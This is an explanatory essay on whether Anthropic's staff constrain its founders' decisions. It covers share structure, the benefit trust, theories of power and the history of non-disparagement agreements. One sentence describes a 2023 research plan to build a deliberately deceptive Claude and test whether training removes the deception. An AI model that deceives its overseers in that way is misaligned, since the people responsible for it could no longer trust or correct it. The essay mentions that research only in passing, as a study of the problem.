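# How outsiders can infer whether Anthropic staff constrained leadership decisions

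## Who decides at Anthropic and who its staff are

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took the dangers of AI too lightly. Many of the people they hired also worried about those dangers. Some defenders of the company argue that having so many worried employees leads Anthropic's leaders to make safer decisions than they otherwise would.

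An invented case shows why outsiders have trouble checking that argument. Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model and then holds it back for two months of further testing, as many of its researchers had wanted. An outsider sees the delay and perhaps a few approving posts from employees. The leaders may have meant to release the model at once and given way to staff, or they may have planned to wait anyway. Only the first is constraint, meaning that leaders decide against their own preference because of what staff did or might have done. To tell the two apart, an outsider first needs to know who makes such decisions and what staff could do about a decision they disliked.

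### The founders, the board and the trust

"Leadership" here means Anthropic's seven co-founders, its other senior executives and its board. "Staff" means everyone else the company employs. Financial Express lists the seven co-founders as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board.

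Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, and its founders kept control of most shareholder votes through a single share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes the arrangement. The share, called Class F, carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose initial members are the seven founders. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and all the voting shares other than Class F together hold the remaining 49.9%. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which cites the final prospectus, the Class F share's voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1% when the company issues new shares.

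Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and four of the seven can settle any ordinary question, so Dario Amodei does not control that share alone. If no majority forms, the Class F vote generally follows the split among the Class A votes. The arrangement should last a long time. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that founders can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing their vote. Libnanews reported that the share starts to wind down after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, and that Anthropic buys it back for nothing after another 450 days. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement. Outside investors therefore cannot use their votes to compel the founders to act.

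The 50.1% mostly makes the founders hard to remove. Their day-to-day power comes from the posts they hold. Stockholders elect directors and vote on proposals, but not on whether to release a model or how long to test it. Executives make those decisions, under a board that can overrule or replace them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a special share, Class T, that gives it the right to elect a majority of the company's board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom the company affects. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it created the trust because this legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to the public. According to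 the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company chose the first trustees, and sitting trustees choose their successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. The blogger thezvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

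The trust directly elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, according to an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News ran as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The other stockholders elect three more, which in practice gives the founders those seats if they vote together. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the Associated Press reported the founders will probably control. A Reuters report on KSL noted that Daniela Amodei is to sit on that committee under an exemption from Nasdaq's usual requirement that members be independent. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gave a simpler account, in which the trust elects four of the seven directors.

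In a dispute with the founders, the trustees could count on three of the seven board seats. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust cannot determine management's everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of directors. This leaves the founders wide discretion over the decisions that matter to worried employees.

Outsiders also can't easily tell what the founders want. The founders left OpenAI over safety and have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They also hold stakes that an NDTV opinion column, *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, estimates at about $20 billion each. The column's writer expects the seven to remain aligned with their chief executive. A cautious decision could therefore be a concession to staff or what the founders already preferred.

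### The staff

Nolan (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and whose members came to see AI as one of the most neglected risks. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal profile, reported that more than half of the founding team had at some point lived in the San Francisco group house that the Amodeis shared. Leaders and staff who had chosen each other for their shared beliefs would have had few serious disagreements about safety at first.

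The company has since grown from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which took both figures from the S-1. Even if nobody left in between, fewer than one in five of the September 2026 staff were there 21 months earlier. Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Dario Amodei may agree. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Just Called His Employees 'A Bunch of Rats'* gives a second-hand report that he has complained in private about recruits who come for the money.

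Anthropic staff held options worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June 2026, and could already exercise about half of them by value. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, the New York Times writer Jasmine Sun counted nearly all of the 5,300 employees as millionaires after the listing. Staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and more later. Those with unvested shares lose money by leaving, and all shareholders lose money if a cautious decision hurts the price. But someone who already has a few million dollars can afford to resign on principle, unlike most employees at most companies.

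"The staff" is an imprecise term. The people whose objections might change a decision about a dangerous model are probably a few hundred researchers, engineers and policy specialists, and outsiders can't tell from a headcount of 5,300 how many of them would object.

### What staff could do, and why leaders might care

Employees have almost no formal say because their Class E shares carry votes only on limited matters. Their leverage is informal and comes in four main kinds.

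Staff can refuse work. If a team declines to train a model, or to build a product for a customer it distrusts, the work is delayed while managers find somebody else. It is hard to judge how much leverage this gives staff in 2026. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, citing an amended filing, that more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September came from Claude. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing that work. An ordinary engineer who refuses work is presumably easier to replace than before, but a researcher who decides what the AI agents should work on may be harder to replace, especially at a company with $6.6 million of revenue per employee.

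Anthropic's staff can leave, as its founders did when they left OpenAI and built what became its chief competitor. Rivals compete hard for experienced researchers, so a departure can both deprive Anthropic of someone's work and strengthen a competitor. Anthropic disclosed that "regrettable attrition", the loss of people it most wanted to keep, was 1% over the 12 months through September, a figure that Freedom Bunker repeated. Anthropic decides which departures are regrettable, so the figure does not count everyone who left. A low figure also does not prove that the threat of leaving is weak, because leaders who take the threat seriously may act to prevent departures.

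Employees can speak up inside the company or outside it. Gupta's *‘Argue with Dario’* reports a podcast in which Amol Avasarala, Anthropic's head of growth, gave an internal example. An employee objected in Dario Amodei's own Slack channel to a remark Amodei had made at a company meeting, and a long debate followed. Avasarala said the company encourages this. But he is a manager praising his employer, and his example concerns how Amodei put something, not a decision that changed. Former employees told the NDTV columnist that colleagues found it hard to contradict the company's view on existential risk. Both accounts could be true if employees feel free to criticize the chief executive's remarks but much less free to question the beliefs on which he founded the company.

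Objecting publicly is harder on staff than objecting internally, and it draws more attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit in September 2026 over safety concerns and made headlines around the world. On the day of the listing, he addressed a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters. Because Anthropic markets itself as responsible, a warning from a former employee damages it in a way the same warning from an outsider would not.

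The last and least visible kind of leverage is that staff shape the technical judgements leaders rely on. Staff design the test for whether a model can help with a cyberattack, choose how hard to push the model, and decide whether an ambiguous result counts as a warning. A leader who reads that the safeguards are not ready may delay a release without anyone having threatened anything. Several of the founders are scientists, so they can dispute the results even though they need staff to run the experiments. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described a 2023 meeting at which Evan Hubinger, a staff researcher, presented a plan to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude and see whether standard training removed the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, ran the meeting and warned him not to assume the answer.

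Leaders with 50.1% of the votes might still give way to staff, partly because they need staff to train models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's filing counted its culture among its core advantages. Leaders who believe that have a reason to avoid decisions that would damage the culture.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days later, after a pressure campaign by Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff. Most of the directors who had fired him left the board. The episode shows that employees can help to undo a decision made at the top of an AI company, but it is little evidence that they would use that influence to promote caution. OpenAI's employees held valuable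 equity, had the main investor on their side, and wanted their chief executive back.

### The company's rules and the outsider's records

People arguing about these decisions often cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published rules on which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Anthropic can change these rules, and early in 2026 it dropped a pledge to halt training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards.

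A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. Much of the content comes from the employees who did the testing, and the company decides what to publish.

An outsider who wants to know whether staff changed a decision can draw on these kinds of record:

- employment and severance agreements whose terms have become public
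- posts and interviews by current staff
- resignations, and what people say after they leave
- leaked internal messages, and press reports that rest on unnamed insiders
- successive versions of the RSP, system cards and other safety reports
- securities filings such as the S-1
- reports by outside evaluators who have tested Anthropic's models or examined its safeguards

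## What it means for staff to constrain a decision

An outsider can learn from those records what Anthropic decided and sometimes who objected. Whether staff constrained the decision also depends on what leaders would have decided without staff influence. Political scientists have argued over such claims since the 1950s, mostly about senators and government agencies, and their definitions apply fairly well to a company.

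### A difference between two outcomes

Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power, because most of the drivers would have gone straight on. Likewise, employees who call for a delay that their leaders have already planned do not constrain the decision.

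For a given decision at Anthropic, Y(1) is what the leaders decided, and Y(0) is what they would have decided without pressure from staff. Pressure includes objections that the leaders expected but never heard. Staff constrained the decision if Y(1) differs from Y(0) and the leaders preferred Y(0).

In an invented case, Anthropic holds back a model for eight weeks of extra testing, so Y(1) is eight weeks. Staff pressure accounts for all eight if the leaders would otherwise have released the model at once, but for only two if they had planned six weeks of testing anyway. In the second case, crediting staff with the whole delay would overstate their effect by a factor of four. Nobody can observe Y(0), although the leaders presumably know more about it than anyone else.

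Dahl worked with probabilities over a class of similar decisions. He took the probability that B responds when A acts, subtracted the probability that B responds when A does nothing, and called the difference M. If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after a televised appeal by the president, and a 0.1 chance without one, M is 0.3. M can also be negative. Dahl's example was a father whose request that his son stay home and mow the lawn makes the son go swimming. A staff protest could backfire in the same way if leaders who were inclined to wait released a model to show that they don't take orders.

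The formula misleads when staff object mainly to plans that leaders already doubt. Suppose Anthropic plans ten releases, and bad test results make the leaders hesitate over five of them. Staff see the same results and object to the same five. The leaders delay those five and release the others on time. M is then 1, its maximum, even if the leaders would have made the same decisions without any objections. Dahl ruled this out in his own example by assuming that nothing else relevant had changed, but in a real company's history something usually has.

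He also required that A's attempt come before B's response. In his example, staff instantly obey every policy a corporation's president announces, but it turns out that the head of sales had proposed each one to him beforehand. Timing can thus reveal influence that isn't visible on an organisation chart. It can also rule influence out. Employees' posts approving of a delay did not cause it if they appeared the day after, though the same people may have argued for it in private weeks earlier.

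### Silent staff and ordinary staff

"Without pressure from staff" can mean either that the same employees kept quiet or that equally skilled researchers and engineers from the wider technology industry, with no special worry about AI, held their jobs instead.

These can give different answers. Suppose an Anthropic researcher runs a test that nobody asked for, finds that a new model is good at cyberattacks, and reports this in a routine memo. Hundreds of her colleagues then sign an internal petition for delay. The leaders delay because of the memo, and would have done so even if the petitioners had kept silent. But if ordinary staff had held all these jobs, perhaps nobody would have run the test, and the model would have been released on schedule.

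Staff can also constrain a decision without the company's unusual hiring deserving any credit. Suppose the leaders drop a contract for mass surveillance only because staff threaten to quit over it. If engineers at any company would have made the same threat, replacing Anthropic's staff with ordinary ones would not have changed the outcome.

People who argue that worried employees make Anthropic safer are comparing them with ordinary staff, while those who say that a particular letter or resignation changed a decision are comparing the outcome with what would have happened if staff had stayed silent. Evidence for one claim may not support the other.

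The comparison with ordinary staff is also harder to define, because it depends on when the imaginary swap takes place. If ordinary staff had replaced Anthropic's in 2021, the company might never have built a leading model, but if they had arrived just before a decision, the leaders would still hold opinions they formed over years of working with the old staff. For most decisions, it is reasonable to imagine the swap at the start of the project in question, with the leaders' beliefs unchanged.

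### When staff and leaders agree

| | Leaders want caution | Leaders do not want caution |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff want caution** | Agreement. A cautious decision reveals nothing about constraint. | Disagreement. A cautious decision may be constraint. |
| **Staff do not want caution** | Disagreement. An incautious decision may be constraint. | Agreement. An incautious decision reveals nothing about constraint. |

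Only the disagreement cells can reveal constraint, because one side has to give way only when staff and leadership disagree. A decision is contested if it falls in one of these cells, meaning that a substantial group of staff wanted one thing and the leadership another. The bottom left cell is easy to forget, but staff can also constrain leaders in the direction of more risk. For example, employees whose wealth depends on the share price might successfully press their leaders to drop a costly delay.

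*Power and Luck*, an essay on theories of power, sets out the philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness, the amount by which trying raises that probability. On Barry's account, people have more power the more opposition they can overcome. In the agreement cells, employees who want caution and work for cautious leaders are lucky in Barry's sense. They may also be powerful, but a run of cautious decisions can't establish that.

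Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence between 1946 and 1954. They wanted to compare what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill, worked against it, or did nothing. No systematic record existed of what senators did before a vote, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl pointed out that a "chameleon", a senator who only guessed how the majority would vote and then voted the same way, would rank highest. A count of how often Anthropic's decisions matched its employees' wishes would have the same flaw. Dahl still kept his definition because he thought it let researchers see exactly where a substitute measure went wrong.

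The table simplifies by treating caution as something people either want or don't. If leaders favour one month of testing and staff favour three, both want caution, but they disagree about the other two months. An outsider therefore needs to find out who wanted more caution and how much more.

### Five routes to the same delay

Suppose, again, that Anthropic delays a model that many staff wanted to delay. At least five routes lead there.

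Staff can constrain a decision through *pressure*. For example, leaders want to release a model, but staff refuse to do the work, threaten to leave or prepare to go public, and the leaders give way.

*Persuasion.* The leaders want to release it until staff show them evidence or arguments that change their minds.

*Anticipated reaction.* The leaders want to release a model but expect an uproar among staff, so they never propose it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich devoted a chapter of *Man and His Government* to influence and what he called the rule of anticipated reactions. One side complies because of what it expects the other to do, even if the other does nothing.

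*Shared beliefs.* The leaders wanted to wait from the start, for the same reasons as their staff.

*Outside pressure.* A regulator, a large customer or an investor forces the delay, and journalists or employees later credit staff.

| Route | If these staff had kept silent | If ordinary staff had held their jobs | Constraint by staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | No delay | Probably no delay | Yes |
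| Persuasion | No delay | No delay, unless they would have made the same case | Disputed |
| Anticipated reaction | Same delay, since nobody had spoken | Probably no delay | Yes |
| Shared beliefs | Same delay | Same delay | No |
| Outside pressure | Same delay | Same delay | No |

Anticipated reaction, where leaders change a decision because they expect staff to object, requires a different comparison. Staff said nothing, so an outsider who asked only what leaders would have decided had staff stayed silent would conclude that staff had no effect. To find the effect, the outsider has to ask what leaders would have decided if they had not expected staff to object.

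Real decisions often involve more than one of these routes. A regulator's question may let staff reopen an argument they had lost, and leaders who partly share their employees' worries may need little persuading. Staff then account for part of the delay, as in the case where they added two weeks to a planned six-week delay.

### Whether persuasion counts

By Dahl's definition, persuasion is power, because the leaders did something they would not otherwise have done. Dahl also used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, by Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, argues that officials have autonomy "of the deepest sort" when they can change what politicians want, as skilled officials did in Daniel Carpenter's history of US government agencies. By the same reasoning, staff who convince their leaders achieve more than staff who hold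 out until their leaders give in, since convinced leaders may make the next cautious decision unprompted.

An older definition supports the opposite conclusion. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the chance of realising one's will "even against the resistance of others". Barry's definition also depends on resistance, and leaders whom staff have convinced are no longer resisting by the time they decide.

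The disagreement matters because people want different things from Anthropic's staff. Someone who cares only whether the company behaves more safely has no reason to discount persuasion. But someone who hopes that staff would stop leaders who had become reckless, or who had too much money at stake to listen, needs to know whether staff can win without convincing them, and persuasion is no evidence of that. It is therefore clearer to use "constraint" only for decisions that leaders made against their own preference, and to call persuasion "influence".

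In practice, it is hard to tell whether staff constrained leaders or persuaded them. When a safety team reports that a model's safeguards aren't ready, leaders hear a technical judgement, but they may also suspect that the team will resign if they ignore it. Leaders who gave way because they feared resignations can later say that the evidence convinced them, which sounds better, and they may come to believe it.

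### What quiet can mean

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same visible facts. The best-known case in political science concerns the US Congress and the agencies that carry out its laws.

*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) argues that Congress could fully control regulatory agencies while rarely intervening. Agencies that expected hearings and budget cuts if they strayed would not stray, so Congress would seldom need what the article calls the "club behind the door". Many scholars had thought that agencies ran themselves, because Congress seldom held hearings about them and routinely approved their budgets and appointments, but the same pattern would appear if Congress were in full control. *The congressional-bureaucratic system* (Weingast, 1984) says that much of the earlier evidence on the question "is not evidence at all".

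*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) explains how Congress can control agencies without watching them. Instead of routinely examining what agencies do ("police patrols"), Congress can rely on affected citizens and interest groups to complain when an agency does something they dislike ("fire alarms"). Fire alarms take legislators much less effort, but while nobody complains, Congress appears to be neglecting its job.

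At Anthropic, the staff are in the place of Congress and the leaders in the place of the agency, which is the reverse of what an organisation chart would suggest. If a year passes with no open letter and no resignation on principle, the leaders may have avoided everything that would provoke their staff, the staff may have so little influence over them that nobody bothers to object, or the two sides may have agreed. The company's low figure for regrettable attrition is consistent with all three explanations.

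Conflict is also hard to interpret. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2013) note in *Influencing the Bureaucracy* that Congress may be most visibly active when it has failed to direct an agency, so a burst of hearings can indicate a lack of influence. Similarly, a wave of resignations at Anthropic might mean that staff had already lost the argument internally.

Weingast and Moran tried to decide between the explanations by finding a moment when the supposed controllers changed. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices and had aggressively protected consumers for most of the 1970s. They measured senators' views with scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. Those scores alone predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC's mix of cases followed the scores of the Senate subcommittee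 that oversaw it. When the subcommittee favoured consumer activism, for instance, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act.

Nearly the whole subcommittee turned over after the 1976 election. Its average score fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the full Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 Congress criticized the FTC in public hearings, and it later halted the agency's most controversial work. Weingast and Moran thought the agency had been obedient all along and that new overseers were punishing it for doing what the old ones had wanted, whereas newspapers described a runaway agency that Congress had finally brought under control. Because Weingast and Moran's estimates stop in 1976, the 1979 clash illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

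Clinton and colleagues instead surveyed the officials being influenced. They asked 6,690 federal executives how much influence Congress, the White House and others had over their agency's policy, and 2,225 executives in 128 agencies and bureaus answered at least in part. Officials know when they have dropped a plan for fear of Congress, even if no outsider could. Congress had less influence relative to the president where more of its committees were involved, possibly because many overseers disagree with each other or leave the work to somebody else. Some of this may apply to Anthropic's 5,300 employees, among whom a small group that agrees could have more influence than a large group that is divided.

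The equivalent survey at Anthropic would have to question the leaders, since they are the people staff might constrain. Leaders have reason to overstate staff influence, because a company that uses its culture to recruit benefits from telling employees that their views count.

### Issues that never come up for decision

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz published "Two Faces of Power", which criticised scholars for studying only decisions that people had visibly fought over. They argued that people also exercise power by keeping some issues from reaching a decision at all. They later called this "nondecision-making", in which people use a community's values, procedures and institutions to limit decisions to safe questions.

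Staff could hold this kind of power at Anthropic. If everyone knows that researchers would revolt over a certain military product, no manager will spend months on a proposal for it, and the idea will be dropped without a meeting or a memo. Anticipated reaction this early leaves even less evidence than a plan that leaders draft and then withdraw.

Leaders can also keep questions from being raised, and they probably have more of this power than staff because they set the agenda and chose much of the culture. Staff may argue freely about how long to test a model while nobody asks whether Anthropic should build such models at all. The reluctance to question the company's view on existential risk, which former employees described to NDTV's columnist, is roughly what Bachrach and Baratz would lead one to expect. An outsider who counts only the disputes that surfaced could find that staff won half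 of them and miss that leaders had already settled the larger question.

Critics complained that the idea lumps together issues that somebody deliberately suppressed and issues that never came up because of an institution's ordinary habits. *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1975) replies to one of them, Geoffrey Debnam. The critics have a point here. If managers' fear of the staff keeps anyone at Anthropic from proposing a military product, the staff have constrained a decision, but they haven't if the idea would never occur to anyone there.

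### Objections to inferring hidden power from silence

A claim that staff have hidden power is worthless if it treats protest as proof that they matter and silence as proof that leaders obey them in advance, because no observation could count against it. Defenders of anticipated reactions can reply that, under their theory, leaders' plans should change when they come to expect something different from their staff, even if nobody protests before or after. Weingast and Moran looked for a change of that kind. Someone who asserts hidden constraint at Anthropic without identifying such a change has a hypothesis but no evidence yet.

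Terry Moe criticized the Congress studies in 1987 on other grounds. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of anonymous student notes on his article, he objected that these theorists had shown how Congress could control an agency and then assumed that it did. He thought Congress's powers were weak because cutting a budget is a strange way to punish an agency for doing too little, new laws are hard to pass, and the president makes the appointments. He also argued that the FTC studies left out Richard Nixon, who had appointed two chairmen in a row to turn a sleepy patronage office into an active agency, while Congress mostly went along.

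Both of Moe's points apply to Anthropic. That staff could walk out doesn't show that leaders fear it, especially if Claude now does much of the work that a walkout would interrupt. And a cautious turn that looks like deference to staff may have had another source, such as a founder who wanted it all along, just as Nixon was behind the change in Moe's example. Supporters of the theory can cite Feinstein's later *Congress in the Administrative State*, which holds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do and so gives them something to fear. But Congress holds hearings often enough to remind agencies of this, while Anthropic's staff have given their leaders few such reminders, at least in public. The clearest demonstration of what employees can do to an AI company's leadership took place at OpenAI in 2023.

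Constraint through anticipated reactions depends on what leaders believe staff would do, and leaders can be wrong. They might shelve a plan for fear of mass resignations that wouldn't have happened, in which case staff constrained them without being willing to leave. Or they might go ahead because they believe nobody would mind, and then lose fifty researchers. In that case staff were willing to leave, but leaders found out too late for it to affect the decision.

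A year without visible conflict between staff and leaders gives an outsider no reason to change their view of how much staff constrain Anthropic's leaders. Staff and leaders may have agreed, leaders may have feared how staff would react, or leaders may not have cared what staff thought. Agreement is the simplest explanation, and it will often be correct at a company that hired for shared beliefs, but it needs evidence as much as the other two do.

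## Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

Former employees know more than outsiders about dealings between Anthropic's staff and its leaders, and they no longer have a manager to please. If they say little, it does not necessarily mean there was little to tell, because some of them had signed contracts promising not to criticise the company. At least one of those contracts also forbade the signer to reveal that it existed.

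### Three promises of silence

Suppose a researcher resigns because Anthropic's leaders released a model two months earlier than her team had recommended. Three kinds of promise could limit what she says about it.

Companies need confidentiality clauses to protect trade secrets, such as training methods, but the clauses usually also cover what people said in meetings and wrote in internal documents. An employee bound by such a clause may tell a journalist that Anthropic releases models too quickly, but not that her team's report recommended waiting and that the chief executive rejected it.

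Someone bound by a non-disparagement clause can't criticise the company at all, even using only public information. She couldn't share her general opinion about release dates either.

The last promise is to keep the agreement itself secret. It stops her from explaining her silence, so people who notice that she has never complained will probably assume she left on good terms.

Non-disparagement clauses are especially likely to suppress evidence that staff constrained a decision, because giving that evidence means criticizing the leaders for wanting to be less careful. A former employee who had signed such a clause could safely say that everyone at Anthropic agreed on a delay, but not that staff had to force it on the chief executive. Confidentiality agreements bar both accounts, though a company can permit the ones it likes. Anthropic's head of growth, for example, was free to describe on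 a podcast how an employee had argued with Dario Amodei.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

These contracts became a public issue after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on 17 May 2024 that she had seen the one OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

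*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong soon afterwards, tried to work out how many people this had silenced. It gave an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff and estimated that more than 500 might have signed. Only five had publicly said that OpenAI had since released them. The list included people who had gone on to test AI models or advise governments on AI policy, as well as Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. The compilers did not know which of these people had signed, and several soon wrote in to say that they hadn't.

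People also disagreed about how much the agreement prohibited. The compilers first read it as a ban on anything that might harm OpenAI's finances or reputation. Jacob Hilton argued that the part about interfering with the business only stopped people from stealing its commercial relationships, and the compilers added a note that he might be right. One former employee had assumed when signing that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

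OpenAI began to release people by email, but this did not immediately let them speak. A former employee from 2017 wrote that his email freed him from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on mentioning the agreement, so he had to write back and get permission before announcing his release. OpenAI told others by email that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. An outsider counting announcements in those weeks would have underestimated how many people OpenAI had released.

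### The claim about Anthropic

By July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had posted there that Anthropic had offered at least one current or former employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company and never to tell anyone about the promise. He said he was confident of this from private information he could not share. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened someone's vested equity, and he would not say how many cases he knew of because he wanted to protect his sources.

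Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum that Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements by default, and into some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He wrote that the company had since decided that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed was free to say so, he said, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. He added that the company regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could disclose them.

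Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, then described his own agreement. He had been paid cash to sign and had no equity to lose. Anthropic had paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, and he had negotiated changes to other terms but had not challenged the secrecy. After Habryka's claim appeared, he asked Anthropic to release him, and it lifted the bans on both criticism and disclosure.

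Nanda published the wording of both clauses. In the first, he and Anthropic each promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other. The exceptions covered reports of crimes and regulatory breaches, and disclosures that British employment law protects. In the second, they promised to keep secret the agreement's existence, its terms, and the circumstances that led to the end of his contract. Keeping those circumstances secret would hide why a person resigned, which is what an outsider most wants to know.

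### Whether the old terms were "unclear"

Habryka called McCandlish's remark about unclear agreements "a straightforward lie", because the terms he knew about plainly forbade signers from mentioning them. Nanda confirmed that his own agreement was explicit, though he thought McCandlish might not have known about it.

McCandlish replied that Anthropic was not denying that it had ever offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so, whatever the agreement said. Habryka asked him to confirm directly that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign such agreements, because he thought the first statement had implied the opposite.

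The clause Nanda published clearly requires the signer to keep the agreement's existence confidential, so McCandlish was wrong to describe at least that contract as unclear. His description may have been accurate for others, and Nanda's guess that McCandlish didn't know is plausible. Anthropic's first account of its agreements still made them sound less restrictive than at least one of them was, and outsiders learned this only because a signer published the text.

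McCandlish's reply also contained an exception: Anthropic would continue to honour its own non-disparagement and non-disclosure obligations, such as those in mutual agreements. On the most natural reading, this limits what Anthropic may say about former employees but leaves them free to speak about the company. A former employee's one-sided account of a dispute over safety could therefore go uncorrected, because Anthropic may have promised not to contradict it.

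### Were the clauses routine?

A startup founder defended Anthropic in the same discussion. A leading investor and a leading law firm had each given him a template severance letter for his own company, and both templates banned disparagement and required the agreement to be kept confidential. He explained that people whom a company dismisses often have an incomplete idea of why, and that the company can't easily answer them in public without legal risk. Keeping the terms secret stops other employees from demanding the same payment. Someone who refuses an ordinary severance offer loses perhaps a few weeks' or months' extra salary, whereas OpenAI's staff stood to lose shares they had already earned.

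Two templates are a small sample, but the defence is convincing about motive. A young company that copied its lawyer's standard letter would have ended up with these clauses even if nobody meant to hide anything about AI safety.

Critics replied that Anthropic asked the public to trust it partly because its employees would hold it to account, so it had more reason than most companies to read the standard letter carefully. They also thought a narrower contract would have met the legitimate need. A company could pay someone not to complain about being fired, let them disclose the payment, and leave them free to criticise its conduct years later.

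They objected to the timing as well. By its own account Anthropic started removing the terms two weeks after the news about OpenAI, yet it announced nothing until Habryka made his claim. (Whether employees or bad publicity brought about the change is a separate question.)

Some participants cared most about whether leaders had chosen these terms or failed to notice them. One wrote that it would be much worse if Anthropic had insisted on the clause after a departing employee asked to remove it. According to a later account that gives no names, this happened at least once. If it did, "routine" explains how the clause got into the letter but not why the company kept it there. Motive matters a good deal for judging Anthropic's leaders but less for judging the evidence, because a clause that a lawyer inserted out of habit restricts what the signer can say as much as one that leaders chose.

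### What the release changed

Nobody outside the company knows how many people signed. Nanda did, and there was probably at least one other, since he did not think he was the person Habryka had in mind. The total may well be small, because companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss, not to everyone who leaves. An employee who left in June 2023 also wrote that Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement. Someone asked McCandlish whether people who resigned had received severance agreements too. If they had, the number would be larger.

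McCandlish gave every signer permission to reveal that they had signed, but his promise not to enforce the ban on criticism covered only concerns about safety. Nanda asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the ban on other subjects, and soon afterwards reported that the company had released him from the whole ban. He encouraged other signers to write to Anthropic but could not promise that they would get the same treatment. A former employee who wanted to criticise something else, such as how Anthropic treats its customers, might therefore have had to ask permission first, which would have alerted the company.

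The legal force of such promises is also uncertain. A former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, pointed out that her original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, but OpenAI had released her by email. A founder's comment on a forum is even less formal. In practice it would be very hard for Anthropic to sue someone for relying on it, but a cautious person with a lot to lose might still prefer a signed letter.

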